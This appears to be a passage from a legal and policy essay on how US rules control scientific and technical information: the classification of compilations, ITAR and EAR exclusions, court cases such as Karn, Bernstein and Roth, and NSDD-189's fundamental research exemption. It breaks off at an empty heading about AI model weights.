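Officials disagree about when to classify compilations of unclassified items. Quist (1991) suggests in *Classification of Compilations of Information* that this is partly because "compilation" covers two things. In one, the compiler adds no substance, as when a clerk makes a map of land ownership from public records or lists the titles in a catalogue. In the other, an expert selects the reliable items or comments on them, as in a technical handbook or a review article.

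Quist would never classify a compilation that a clerk could assemble from released information. He relies on what classifiers call the keystone principle, an Energy Department rule that officials must not divide classified information so finely that every part is unclassified. If a clerk can assemble a secret from released parts, Quist concludes that officials probably released a part they should have withheld. To avoid such mistakes, he wants officials to assume that every reader is an expert who knows all the related information already released.

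He also argues that releasing an unclassified item does no damage by definition, so releasing any number of them does none. He admits an exception when officials weigh risks against benefits. Suppose ten items each carry a risk of 1 and a benefit of 2, but all ten provide the same benefit. Each item would be approved for release on its own, but together they carry a risk of 10 and still have a benefit of only 2.

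An expert's compilation may be classified if what the expert added is secret by itself or becomes secret in combination with the rest. Morland's article is closer to this kind, and Warren's emphasis on the skill of selection fits it. But the keystone principle helps little here, because although officials can withhold a piece from their own files, they cannot withdraw physics textbooks, and they would have had difficulty predicting which guesses a determined journalist would make.

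Quist considered and rejected another exception, for compilations that take great effort to produce. He accepted that officials may classify scientific data that a rival could obtain only with substantial expert work, but not a list that requires only long clerical work. A very long list could therefore be unclassified even if it would save a rival months of labour.

Courts have been less consistent. Quist discusses four cases in which people asked the government for lists.

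| Year | What the list contained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Unclassified titles of military research reports | The court ordered the Defense Department to release the unclassified entries |
| 1978 | Titles of National Security Council studies and decisions, in date order | The court let the government withhold the list, but left open a later request for titles in scrambled order |
| 1982 | Readiness ratings of the Army's 168 major combat units | The trial court ordered release, but the appeals court reversed the order |
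| 1987 | Titles and summaries of military research | The appeals court accepted classification by compilation, but sent the case back to establish, among other things, how much was already in public libraries |

The 1978 decision fits Quist's rule fairly well, because the dates showed when particular issues had worried the government. The 1982 decision is harder to reconcile with the rule. The trial judge had pointed out that 168 people could each ask for one unit's rating, but the appeals court deferred to the Army, which said the full list contained an "added factor". Quist uses that phrase to fit the decision to his rule, yet he says in a footnote that the supposed factor, the Army's combat potential, was just what a reader could deduce from the individual ratings. On that reading, the court let the Army classify a compilation with no added value.

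Critics object that the doctrine gives officials too much discretion. In a later version of his paper, Quist repeats another writer's example of a guide that treats the location of one missile silo as unclassified but the locations of all 500 as secret. The guide does not specify how to classify a list of 23, or of 499. In 1956 a Defense Department committee under Charles Coolidge called classifying such compilations an attempt "to do the impossible". In July 2008 the Navy instructed writers of classification guides to consider compilation because of the volume of data on its networks. The Federation of American Scientists responded that the practice "lends itself to misuse" because it depends on even more subjective judgements than ordinary classification does.

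### Why reviewing one document at a time fails

The critics are right about the discretion, but the doctrine addresses a real problem. A school, for example, might want to keep the day of a surprise staff picnic secret. The picnic will be on a weekday, and everyone knows it needs the playing field, a coach and the school cook. A reviewer must stop any notice that gives away the day. Three notices arrive, and none mentions a picnic.

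| What a reader has seen | Days still possible |
|---|---|
| Field closed on Monday and Tuesday | Wednesday, Thursday, Friday |
| No coaches on Wednesday | Monday, Tuesday, Thursday, Friday |
| Cook away on Friday | Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday |
| Field and coach notices | Thursday, Friday |
| Field and cook notices | Wednesday, Thursday |
| Coach and cook notices | Monday, Tuesday, Thursday |
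| All three notices | Thursday |

A reviewer who reads the three notices separately, or compares them in pairs, will approve them all. Reading the cook's notice more carefully would not help, because it contains nothing secret, and only someone who has seen the other two can work out the day from it. The reviewer needs to know what the school has already released and what a well-informed reader would infer from it. Developers who filter AI training text one passage at a time face a similar difficulty if a model can combine the passages that remain.

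Following Quist's advice, the school could withhold one notice. If it withheld the cook's, readers could not tell whether the day was Thursday or Friday. But someone has to spot the problem before the third notice goes out, and that becomes much harder with more documents. A thousand documents contain about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three, too many to check by hand.

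## ITAR: excluding general principles commonly taught in schools

Unlike nuclear classification, which limits what Americans may tell one another, the ITAR mainly apply when goods or information go to foreigners. They also cover many more subjects. The State Department lists the items it controls, called defense articles, on the United States Munitions List, which includes military aircraft, tanks, radar and body armour. The regulations also cover technical data about these articles. Much of what an aircraft designer needs to know is ordinary physics and engineering. Without an exception for such knowledge, professors with foreign students would need export licences for a good deal of their teaching.

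### What the definition includes and excludes

The definition is in section 120.33 of the regulations. In the text in force on 13 August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical data* includes four kinds of information:

- information "required for" designing, developing, making, operating, testing, maintaining, repairing or modifying defense articles, such as blueprints, photographs and instructions
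- classified information about defense articles and services, and about some military items that the Commerce Department controls
- information under an invention secrecy order
- software directly related to defense articles.

Most disputes over scientific work concern the first kind of technical data, which covers every stage of a weapon's life, from design to repair. Only the word "required" limits it, and section 120.33 does not define that word, although the EAR have their own definition. An engineer needs Newton's laws to design a missile, so on a literal reading a first-year physics textbook would contain technical data.

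ITAR's definition of technical data excludes "general scientific, mathematical, or engineering principles commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities". It also excludes information in the public domain, basic marketing information and general system descriptions, with a further narrow exclusion for some telemetry data.

Whether information is in the public domain depends on where people can get it, regardless of how detailed it is. Section 120.34 now contains the definition, and COGR's *Summary of ITAR Regulations* (2001), a handout from an association of research universities, reproduces an earlier version. That version required information to be published and generally accessible through one of eight channels: bookstores and newsstands, unrestricted subscriptions, a discounted class of mail for periodicals, public libraries, patent offices, open conferences in the United States,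 releases approved by a government agency, and fundamental research at American universities. The conference channel therefore covered a talk at an open conference in Chicago but not the same talk in Toronto.

The exclusion for general system descriptions is unusual because it applies to information about the weapon itself. A manufacturer can publicly describe a drone's purpose and main parts, much as the Energy Department lets anyone explain in general terms how a factory produces nuclear material.

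For a military drone, the definition would probably work as follows.

| Information | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How the shape of a wing affects lift, as engineering courses explain it | Free | General principle |
| A brochure that gives the drone's purpose and main parts | Free | Marketing information |
| A detailed article on airflow in a journal that public libraries hold | Free | Public domain |
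| Unpublished wind-tunnel measurements that engineers made to design the drone's wing | Controlled | Required for design |
| Instructions for repairing its engine | Controlled | Required for repair |

### "General", "principles" and "commonly taught"

Section 120.33 does not define any of these terms either, so exporters have to rely on their ordinary meanings.

"General" presumably rules out information about a particular article. The relation between wing shape and lift applies to airliners and gliders as well as drones. Measurements from one drone's wing may illustrate the same relation, but they are mainly useful for building that wing or a similar one.

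"Principles" seems to mean laws, theories and methods of reasoning, as opposed to individual results. This boundary differs from the one between scientific and technical information. The exclusion covers engineering principles, so it exempts some knowledge of how to make things, but it does not obviously exempt every fact of nature. For example, the strength of a new alloy at a certain temperature is a fact of nature, but few people would call it a principle, and students will not learn it until someone has published it.

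Whether a principle is "commonly taught" depends on what others teach. Section 120.33 does not specify how many institutions must teach it, or whether a doctoral seminar counts as much as a school lesson, so universities have had to settle on working rules. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions* advises staff that the educational exclusions in both the ITAR and the EAR cover instruction in catalogue courses and their teaching laboratories. This rule is easy to apply because an administrator can check a catalogue in minutes. But section 120.33 does not mention catalogues, and a course that only one university offers is hardly common. A laboratory course may also teach much more than principles.

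The exclusion also grows as curricula change, without any decision by the State Department. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, Judge Patel (1996) described how encryption, which governments had once almost monopolised, became an academic discipline within applied mathematics over about twenty years. Tying the exclusion to what schools teach is convenient because officials would probably revise a list of permitted subjects more slowly than universities revise their courses.

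But the exclusion offers little to the first person who teaches something. Suppose a professor designs the first course on a new way of controlling aircraft. Even if her lectures are general, she cannot safely call the method commonly taught, because nobody else teaches it. The same lectures will qualify if forty universities offer the course ten years later, but that cannot happen if every professor waits for others to teach it first.

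Tolman and Smyth avoided this difficulty in 1945 by asking what competent scientists could discover, whether or not anyone was teaching it. A new result that a student could derive from a textbook in an afternoon would pass their test, but under the ITAR the student would have to argue that it was still a general principle, or publish it first.

### Edler Industries and the link to a specific weapon

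Without a licence, Edler Industries and Vernon Edler exported information about a tape-wrapping technique that had applications in missile components. A federal court fined the company $25,000 and gave Edler a suspended two-year sentence, on condition that he spend ten weekends in a jail-type institution. Judge Ely recorded these penalties when the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case in 1978. The defence argued there that the export rules violated the First Amendment.

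The appeals court worried that a broad reading of "technical data" could seriously impede research, publishing and international scientific exchange, so it upheld the rules by reading them narrowly. According to Patel, who applied the decision eighteen years later, the court limited technical data to information "significantly and directly related to specific articles on the Munitions List". When information had both peaceful and military applications, the exporter also had to know, or have reason to know, that the recipient intended the prohibited use.

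This reading gives "general" a clearer meaning. A principle that engineers apply to thousands of products is not directly related to any one of them, whether or not schools teach it. The professor with the new course could therefore also argue that her lectures were too remote from any particular weapon to count as technical data. Under *Edler*, a case depended on the content of the information, judged by its connection with a listed article, and, for dual-use information, on the exporter's knowledge as well. The court did not define "significantly", so borderline cases still depended on judgement.

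According to Judge Richey in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the State Department announced in December 1984 that it would follow this interpretation. But someone who reads only the regulation will not learn about this narrower test, because the phrase "significantly and directly related" does not appear in the 2026 definition. The definition still uses "required" for information and "directly related" for software.

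The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel was not sure that *Edler* had solved the problem. It wrote three memoranda on the technical-data rules between 1978 and 1984, and Patel reports that all three found the rules unconstitutional as they related to academic and scientific speech. The office's examples included a university lecturer and an American engineer who discusses "matters of theoretical interest" with foreign friends at home.

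She also quotes a 1980 notice in which the State Department reminded the public that academic presentations and even informal discussions needed prior approval if they disclosed cryptographic technical data to foreigners. The notice came two years after *Edler* but gave no indication that the court had narrowed the rules.

### Karn: the same code in a book and on a disk

In February 1994 Philip Karn asked the State Department whether the ITAR covered *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that explains how to encrypt messages. One part prints several algorithms as source code, which people can read and software can convert into a working program. Within three weeks, the department replied that the book was in the public domain and outside its control. It said this answer did not cover disks of the code, which readers could get from the author.

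A week later Karn asked about a disk containing the code from the book. This time officials decided he would need a licence. He appealed twice within the State Department. In its final letter in June 1995, the department told him that the disk was a defense article because it contained cryptographic software (State Department, 1995).

Officials treated the printed code as information about encryption but the disk as an encryption product. The Munitions List included cryptographic software as an article in its own right. The public-domain exclusion applied only to technical data, so it could not exempt the software, no matter how many libraries held the same text.

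Karn sued, and Judge Richey ruled for the government in March 1996. He assumed that the First Amendment protected source code, but found that officials wanted to stop foreign intelligence targets from hiding their communications, not to suppress ideas. Karn pointed out that people abroad could already get the algorithms from the book or the internet. Richey would not examine that argument, because he regarded the danger of export as a foreign policy question for the President. He also thought it reasonable to treat the book and the disk differently, since Karn had conceded that a foreign reader would need more time and effort to type in or scan the printed code.

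The printed pages and the disk had the same content, so the medium decided the outcome. The distinction has some merit, because Karn's own application said that the disk was for people who wanted to build encryption into their applications, and a person can use it for that without understanding the code. But the control only made a foreign programmer type or scan a few pages to get the same file. Quist would not have classified a compilation merely to make a rival repeat long clerical work, yet the State Department restricted published information to impose a much shorter clerical task.

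### Bernstein: one method in five forms

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and in two source-code files, one for encrypting and one for decrypting. In June 1992 he asked the State Department whether the ITAR covered them. The reply left him unsure about the paper, so in July 1993 he asked about five items separately. The department changed its position on three of them after he sued.

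| Item | Decision of October 1993 | Position in 1995 and 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Academic paper | Defense article | Not subject to the ITAR |
| Source code for encrypting | Defense article | Defense article |
| Source code for decrypting | Defense article | Defense article |
| Description in English of how to use Snuffle | Defense article | Technical data |
| Instructions in English for programming a computer to use it | Defense article | Technical data |

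The department eventually said that Bernstein could publish or teach the two English explanations freely. He would need a licence only if he exported them to help a foreign person operate cryptographic software, so whether the same page of instructions needed a licence could depend on the author's purpose.

All five items concerned the same mathematics. By 1996 officials distinguished between them by asking whether each one explained the method, told someone how to use it or could become a working program. This was more sensible than their 1993 decision, but Bernstein had to wait nearly two years and go to court to get it. In April 1996, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the department's treatment of the paper "disquieting". The court also held that source code was speech, and found no meaningful difference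 between a programming language and German or French.

In December 1996 Judge Patel struck down the licensing of cryptographic software as a prior restraint. The regulations set no deadline for decisions, provided no prompt review by a court, and did not require officials to go to court to defend a refusal. The government lost because of these procedural faults, which did not concern the content, the medium, the project or the person's knowledge. A law with exactly the same boundary might have survived with better safeguards.

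Patel approved most of the definition of the public-domain exclusion because an ordinary person could recognise its concrete examples, such as libraries and bookstores. Bernstein had complained that the rules were a trap because they exempted published information but could punish the person who published it. Patel thought this was a problem with licensing itself, not with the wording.

By contrast, she held the exclusions for general principles "commonly taught" and for fundamental research void for vagueness. Scientists often published cryptographic algorithms in journals, yet the Munitions List covered such algorithms. A researcher could not tell whether new work was an unregulated contribution to mathematics or a defense article without asking officials first. In applied science, she wrote, what universities commonly teach "may well overlap with what the government might choose to regulate".

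The remedy was awkward because an exclusion protects speakers, and removing it while leaving the rest of the definition alone puts more information under control. Patel avoided that result for encryption because she also held the technical-data rules unenforceable as they related to the software whose licensing she had struck down. She doubted that *Edler* was still good law, but as a trial judge in the same circuit she had to follow it for everything else.

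Neither lawsuit produced a lasting answer. The government moved encryption software from the State Department to the Commerce Department while Karn's appeal was pending, and the appeals court sent his case back without reversing Richey. In Bernstein's case, the Ninth Circuit issued an opinion in 1999 but withdrew it when the court agreed to rehear the case, according to a later filing, *Plaintiff's Opposition to Defendants' Motion*.

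The State Department kept the exclusion that Patel had struck down. It appears in nearly the same words in the 2001 text in COGR's handout, the Code of Federal Regulations (2004) and the version in force in August 2026. The current section dates from March 2022, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), so officials reissued the definition more than 25 years after her ruling and still did not explain what "commonly taught" means.

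### Roth: when the project makes the data military

John Reece Roth was a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville and had published widely on plasma, which is electrically charged gas. He and a former student, Daniel Sherman, had written a paper on how plasma devices can affect airflow. Sherman was a principal of Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a company in which Roth had a minority share.

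According to Judge Martin's 2011 opinion in *United States v. Roth*, the company won an Air Force contract in May 2004 to develop plasma actuators, devices that could control the flight of small military drones. Roth worked on the project as a consultant. The first phase was to design the actuators, and the second was to test them in a wind tunnel and then on a non-military aircraft. Roth signed a subcontract acknowledging that export controls applied to the second phase.

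Roth nevertheless wanted a Chinese doctoral student, Xin Dai, to work on the second phase. After Sherman objected, they agreed that an American student would handle the controlled data at the company while Dai worked at the university without it. The separation ended when Dai began to see the weekly reports. Dai also used a test device called the Force Stand, and an Iranian student had access to it. When Roth proposed replacing Dai with the Iranian student, an administrator sent him to Robin Witherspoon, the university's export-control officer. Roth told her that the project was military but its subject was in the public domain. She concluded that the data were controlled and warned him not to take anything from the second phase abroad.

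In May 2006 Roth travelled to China to give lectures. He took a printed weekly report, a flash drive containing other project reports, and a laptop holding a proposal for another military contract. He also had Dai email him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's address. Nobody opened the files on the drive or the laptop during the trip.

The physics of plasma and airflow was general, and Roth had helped to publish some of it. For export purposes, his work stopped being general when the team began to produce designs and measurements for the drone project. His claim about the public domain was wrong because other people's articles on plasma did not make the Air Force's unpublished test results public. A Defense Department witness testified that the data in the weekly and quarterly reports were unquestionably controlled, partly because they could only be intended for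 military use.

On appeal, Roth offered a better argument. The team planned to test the actuators on a commercial aircraft first, and he had left the project before anyone fitted them to any aircraft, so he said his data had no connection with anything on the Munitions List. The Sixth Circuit disagreed, because the definition covers design and development as well as the finished weapon, and the project's final aim was to put actuators on military drones. The Force Stand was also controlled because engineers had built it to collect data for that project.

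The court's position is easier to defend than Roth's. On his reading, a company could export nearly everything it learned while developing a weapon, as long as it stopped before the first military installation. That would include most solved problems of the kind Groves counted among the atomic secrets.

A drawback of this reasoning is that the same measurements might have been free of control if a different laboratory had made them for an open study of airflow, although a foreign drone designer would have found them just as useful. Whether Roth's data were technical data depended on the project's purpose, and their content mattered mainly as evidence of that purpose. The court did not discuss the exclusion for commonly taught principles, and it had little reason to, because schools do not teach the unpublished weekly results of an Air Force contract. The best-known prosecution of a professor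 under these rules therefore gives almost no guidance on what the exclusion covers.

The government also had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that Roth had intentionally done something he knew was unlawful. If he had acted by mistake, negligently or in the good-faith belief that his conduct was lawful, the jury could not convict him. Roth wanted the judge to also require proof that he knew the items were on the Munitions List. The Sixth Circuit joined several other appeals courts in rejecting that requirement, though one seemed to have accepted it.

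This standard gives some protection to people who honestly misread the exclusions, but it did not help Roth, who had plenty of warning. When Sherman told him what type of Air Force funding would pay for the project, he knew this meant export controls. The subcontract also mentioned them, and Witherspoon had told him directly that the data were controlled. Although the files were unopened, the court thought a jury could infer from the circumstances that he knew what kind of information the proposal contained. His knowledge made him criminally liable only because the project had already made the data subject to control.

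The jury convicted Roth in September 2008 of one count of conspiracy, fifteen counts of illegal exports and one count of wire fraud. The judge sentenced him, at 72, to 48 months in prison and two years of supervised release, according to the Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. After the Sixth Circuit upheld the convictions in January 2011, Roth asked the Supreme Court to decide whether he had to know about the Munitions List to be guilty. The attempt failed, which the Export Law Blog said left him almost no legal recourse.

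## NSDD-189 and the EAR: exempting research by how it is conducted

The Air Force project made Roth's measurements subject to control, although he had openly published on the same physics. National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in 1985, and the EAR also take into account how research is conducted, but they do so to exempt it. If scientists work openly and intend to publish, their results are usually free of export controls, however useful a foreign military might find them. The policy came out of a dispute over whether American universities were helping to arm the Soviet Union.

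### The dispute of 1982

In January 1982 Admiral Bobby Inman, deputy director of the CIA, told a meeting of scientists that their wish to publish inevitably conflicted with the government's need to protect some information. Two months later Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, described Soviet intelligence as a "gigantic vacuum cleaner" for formulas, patents, blueprints and know-how. He listed academics' attachment to their independence among the weaknesses it exploited. In *What price security?*, the physicist Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, recounts both speeches. He adds that weapons increasingly depended on technologies with civilian uses, such as microelectronics, and that intelligence agencies thought the American military lead was shrinking.

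Federal agencies had already begun to restrict scientific communication, and researchers feared further restrictions. In March 1982, officials of the National Academy of Sciences and the Defense Department agreed to set up a panel under Corson to study the question, according to the preface to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

The dispute worsened while the panel was at work. In August, Defense Department officials summoned speakers at an optical engineering conference in San Diego to a hotel room and asked whether the department had sponsored their work and whether they had cleared their papers. Physics Today reported that participants withdrew more than 150 of the 626 papers. One engineer said that nobody had asked for a withdrawal, but that the penalties for breaking export law were frightening enough. *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May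 Kill It Off, Scientists Fear* (Ackland and Atlas, 1982) described a professor, Hajime Sakai, whom officials ordered not to present two papers that he said drew on the open literature.

### What the Corson panel found

The panel's 19 members included a former director of the National Security Agency, a former under secretary of defense and six current or former university presidents. All received secret intelligence briefings, and six attended more highly classified ones.

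The National Academies report concluded that technology was leaking to the Soviet Union and that a significant part of the leakage had damaged American security. But intelligence officials showed its panel no documented case of a serious loss that resulted directly from open scientific communication. According to the report, the Soviet Union gained more from legal purchases of equipment, espionage, illegal trade and transfers through other countries.

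Soviet scientists learned from American publications. The panel thought this might not help Soviet weapons much in the short run, because Soviet weapon designers were conservative and secrecy separated them from the researchers who could best understand the papers.

The panel's finding is more persuasive than a complaint from universities would have been, because the panel had access to secret evidence. But the panel could consider only losses that the agencies had detected, and a designer who takes an idea from a journal leaves less evidence than one who buys a machine.

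The panel worried more about visitors than about papers. Some university projects, particularly in microelectronics, developed what the panel called recipes, the practical steps that turn a scientific principle into a product. A visitor has to work beside experienced researchers for a long time to acquire this know-how, so the panel saw the danger in "the immersion of a suspect visitor in a research program" rather than in a casual look at equipment or data.

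Its general strategy was "security by accomplishment", which closely resembles the security by achievement that Ridenour had recommended in 1945. It wanted no restrictions on university research, basic or applied, unless the technology met all of these criteria:

- It is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
- It has identifiable direct military applications, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
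- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
- The United States is the only source of information about it, or any other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Few fields would meet all four criteria. Research on monoclonal antibodies, which are laboratory-made copies of a single immune protein, was advancing quickly, but the panel saw no way it could produce a significant military advance. Aerodynamic design was important to air forces, but the field was mature and changed slowly. Part of microelectronics was the most visible candidate.

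The criterion about sources resembles the independent-discovery test, but it concerns who has the information now rather than how long others would need to find it. A result that any good foreign laboratory could reproduce in a month would still meet the criterion if only Americans had it.

For technologies that met all four criteria but did not warrant classification, the panel would allow two kinds of limit. The government could bar citizens of named countries from joining a project it funded, though not from entering university buildings or attending classes. It could also ask to see manuscripts when researchers submitted them to a journal. It would then have 60 days to request changes but could not require them. The panel wanted these terms in the research contract so that scientists would know them before starting work. It advised officials not to use the ITAR or the EAR for such cases.

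Corson thought voluntary review had worked in cryptography. In about 1978, a researcher in Milwaukee applied for a patent on a cryptographic invention and eventually received a postcard saying that his work was secret and he could not discuss it. After the row that followed, cryptographers began sending papers to the National Security Agency at the same time as they sent them to publishers. By early 1983 they had submitted about 50, and Corson believed the agency had suggested changes to a couple of them. Some researchers declined to take part. The panel did not think the arrangement would work in other fields, because cryptography was then so small that everyone in it knew one another.

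### The directive of 1985

NSDD-189, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), defines fundamental research as basic or applied work in science and engineering whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". It contrasts this with proprietary research and with industrial development, design, production and product use, whose results companies or governments ordinarily restrict.

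The term "fundamental" is slightly misleading. Under the directive, an engineer who tests a better battery and publishes the results is doing fundamental research, even though the aim is practical. The European exemption, by contrast, is for basic scientific research. The directive's definition does not mention the subject of the research or how dangerous its results might be.

The directive's main rule is that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires controlling the results of federally funded research, the government must classify them. Each agency must consider whether to classify a project before awarding the money, and must periodically review its grants and contracts afterwards.

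The directive was simpler than the proposal from Corson's panel, which had three categories: open research, classified research, and a few grey areas under contractual limits. The directive kept only the first two as general policy. This gave researchers a clearer rule but left officials without a milder option where full secrecy would be excessive.

NSDD-189 forbids restrictions on unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". The Atomic Energy Act is such a statute, so an open university project could still produce Restricted Data.

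### How the EAR apply the idea

NSDD-189 governs how agencies treat research they fund. Section 734.8 of the EAR, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), covers whether a university may discuss a result with a foreign student. As of 17 August 2026, BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* exempts technology and software that arise from fundamental research and are "intended to be published".

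The EAR defines fundamental research much as the directive does, but it includes mathematics and explicitly requires that the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The exemption does not depend on federal funding, and a company's researchers can qualify under the same conditions.

Research is "intended to be published" only if the researchers are free to publish it without restriction. Wanting to publish is not enough if a sponsor can forbid it, but some kinds of review before publication are acceptable.

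| Arrangement | Does the exemption cover the results? |
|---|---|
| A sponsor may briefly delay a paper to protect patent rights | Yes |
| A sponsor checks that a paper does not reveal confidential information it supplied | Yes |
| A federal laboratory reviews papers by its own scientists | Yes |
| A contract reminds researchers that export laws exist | Yes |
| A sponsor may refuse permission to publish | Not until the restriction ends |
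| A government funder bars foreign citizens from the project | Only if the researchers have satisfied the government's controls and are free to publish |
| A company decides to keep one result as a trade secret | Not for that result |

If research loses the exemption, the EAR apply to it, and whether the researchers need a licence then depends on the technology, its destination and who will receive it.

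The Corson panel proposed barring foreign citizens from projects as a mild alternative to classification, and did not want the EAR to apply in these cases. Under section 734.8, however, accepting such a bar can bring a project's unpublished results under the EAR.

Universities often apply a simpler and stricter rule. The SUNY Research Foundation's *Export Control Exclusions and Exceptions* tells State University of New York staff that they lose the exemption if they accept any restriction on publication, let a sponsor approve papers or limit foreigners' access. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California gives its scientists much the same advice. Read literally, these rules would end the exemption even for a short patent delay, which the regulation permits. But an administrator can apply them by reading the contract, without understanding the science.

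The exemption covers information and software, but not goods. A laboratory may publish everything it learns about a new sensor and still need a licence to send the sensor abroad. The exemption also does not cover controlled technology that someone releases to researchers for their work. If a manufacturer lends a university confidential drawings of a controlled pump so that engineers can study why it vibrates, the engineers' findings may be free of control, but showing the drawings to a foreign student could be a deemed export.

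### Publication and teaching

Section 734.7 exempts information already available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution. Examples include library collections, open conferences and public websites. Authors may also send an unpublished manuscript to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers if they intend to make it public once a journal accepts it.

The EAR are less restrictive than the ITAR, at least for online material. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) describes a 2016 appeals court ruling that the ITAR, unlike the EAR, do not exempt information released on the internet without government approval, unless it qualifies as public in some other way.

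The exemption depends on whether the public can get the document, which can lead to odd results. *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, an older set of official questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations, discussed a doctoral thesis on controlled technology. The author could send a copy to a colleague overseas if the university library kept the thesis on open shelves and listed it in the catalogue, but the EAR applied if readers could not readily get it there.

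There are two exceptions for material that people can use without understanding it. Published encryption software can remain subject to the EAR. The regulations still treat a printed book of encryption source code differently from the same code in electronic form, a distinction Karn challenged in the 1990s. The EAR also cover computer files, even ones on the open internet, that are ready for a machine to use in producing a firearm or its frame or receiver.

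Section 734.3 exempts information released "by instruction in a catalog course or associated teaching laboratory" of an academic institution. According to SUNY's guidance, this exemption "focuses on venue", while its ITAR counterpart focuses on subject matter. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Export controls and educational information* calls the EAR version broad and relatively unambiguous.

If a professor designs the first course on a new way of controlling aircraft, the EAR exempts what she teaches as long as it is a catalogue course. But SUNY warns that she may lose the exemption if she gives the same information to a foreign student outside class.

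### One finding in two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories independently measure how a new coating wears at high temperatures, using the same equipment and getting the same numbers. A university team intends to publish its results and has accepted no restrictions. A company team keeps its results confidential because they might help it sell engines. The university team can discuss the numbers with a foreign colleague without a licence, but the company team may need one. If the university publishes first, anyone can use its paper, but that does not make the company's unpublished report public.

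Reviewers therefore do not have to decide whether a result is a fact of nature or a technical method. They can look at contracts and publication plans, which exist before there are any results. The rule also makes some sense for security, because requiring a licence to email a paper to one foreign colleague would achieve nothing once the paper is on a public website.

The obvious objection is that a dangerous result can qualify for exemption as easily as a harmless one, a point the export lawyers Kimberly Strosnider and Doron Hindin made to the Academies' committee in 2017. A researcher's decision to publish unrestricted, unclassified work can remove it from the EAR, however sensitive it is. The lawyers also warned that tightening the rules might backfire, because scientists might avoid showing papers to the government before publication and rely on the exemptions for public material.

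### "Required" technology

If none of these exemptions applies, whether the information is controlled depends on its content. The EAR define technology very broadly, as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, but for many items the controls cover only technology that is "required".

BIS defines "required" technology as "only that portion" of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or exceeding the controlled performance, characteristics or functions. Its example is a product that is controlled if it runs at 400 megahertz (MHz) or more. Production techniques A, B and C together can achieve no more than 399 MHz. Adding D and E lets a manufacturer reach 400 MHz, so only D and E are required technology.

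The manufacturer needs all five techniques, but "required" here covers only what makes the difference between an uncontrolled product and a controlled one. Newton's laws would not count as required technology for a missile, because people need them just as much to design a bicycle.

Adding some invented figures to the example shows where the test becomes harder to apply.

| Techniques used | Highest speed | Is the product controlled? |
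|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 399 MHz | No |
| A, B, C and D | 410 MHz | Yes |
| A, B, C and E | 399 MHz | No |
| All five | 420 MHz | Yes |

D is clearly required, because adding it takes the product past the limit. E has no effect without D, but with D it adds another 10 MHz. Since the definition covers "achieving or exceeding" the controlled level, E probably counts as well. An engineer who had tested E only with A, B and C would have no reason to suspect this, so a technique can look harmless until someone considers it with the others.

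The test also depends on officials choosing a sensible limit. If ordinary products improve to 500 MHz and the limit stays at 400 MHz, D and E remain required even though every manufacturer uses them. Some controlled characteristics are not numerical. Certain military aircraft, for example, are controlled because they are specially designed "for military use", and any technology peculiar to giving them that characteristic is required, regardless of its significance.

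BIS also applies the phrase "peculiarly responsible" to equipment. In its example, a garage door opener could send an electrical signal to an explosive charge, but it does not count as specially designed to set off explosives because it works only at short range and lacks the advanced encoding that purpose-built firing equipment usually needs. An item must have the particular properties that the control is meant to capture, so the possibility of misuse is not enough.

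The two approaches work in sequence. If university researchers discover D in an open project and intend to publish it, the EAR do not apply, even though D is exactly what a foreign manufacturer lacks. The 400 MHz limit matters if a company discovers D and keeps it confidential.

### Pressure on the exemption

Officials have repeatedly questioned the policy, especially after the terrorist attacks of 2001. In March 2002 the Defense Department circulated a draft regulation that would have extended information controls to basic and applied research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*. Officials also discussed a category of "sensitive, but unclassified" information, which might have covered research that NSDD-189 leaves open. Opponents replied that new restrictions would harm science and that terrorists could make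 only limited use of the results.

The microbiologists Michael Imperiale and David Relman revived the idea of grey areas in a paper for the 2017 Academies study. They argued that much research falls between what scientists should share openly and what officials should classify, and that some life-science research might need restrictions. Imperiale added that openness was less risky in 1985, when the United States had a large technological lead. With that lead reduced, he suggested temporarily slowing access to dangerous information. Other participants argued that American secrecy would accomplish less now that other countries fund and publish such research themselves, and they preferred to work on countermeasures.

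In 2019 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, examined foreign influence on universities for the National Science Foundation. Its report, *Fundamental Research Security*, recommended reaffirming NSDD-189 and discouraged new intermediate categories of control. It called for researchers to disclose their foreign commitments fully and treated failure to do so as a breach of research integrity. Disclosure addresses hidden obligations to a foreign government but does little about dangerous results that honest scientists publish.

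Security officials and universities tend to worry about different risks. Officials see foreign governments deliberately collecting whatever American laboratories leave open, and NSDD-189 itself acknowledged that this could become a more significant problem. Universities have no general system for keeping people away from unclassified work, and they train students in the same laboratories where they do research, so an intermediate category would require them to start checking who may enter a room or join a project. The Corson panel's criteria would limit that burden to a few fields, but only if officials resisted adding more.

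### The rule on AI model weights

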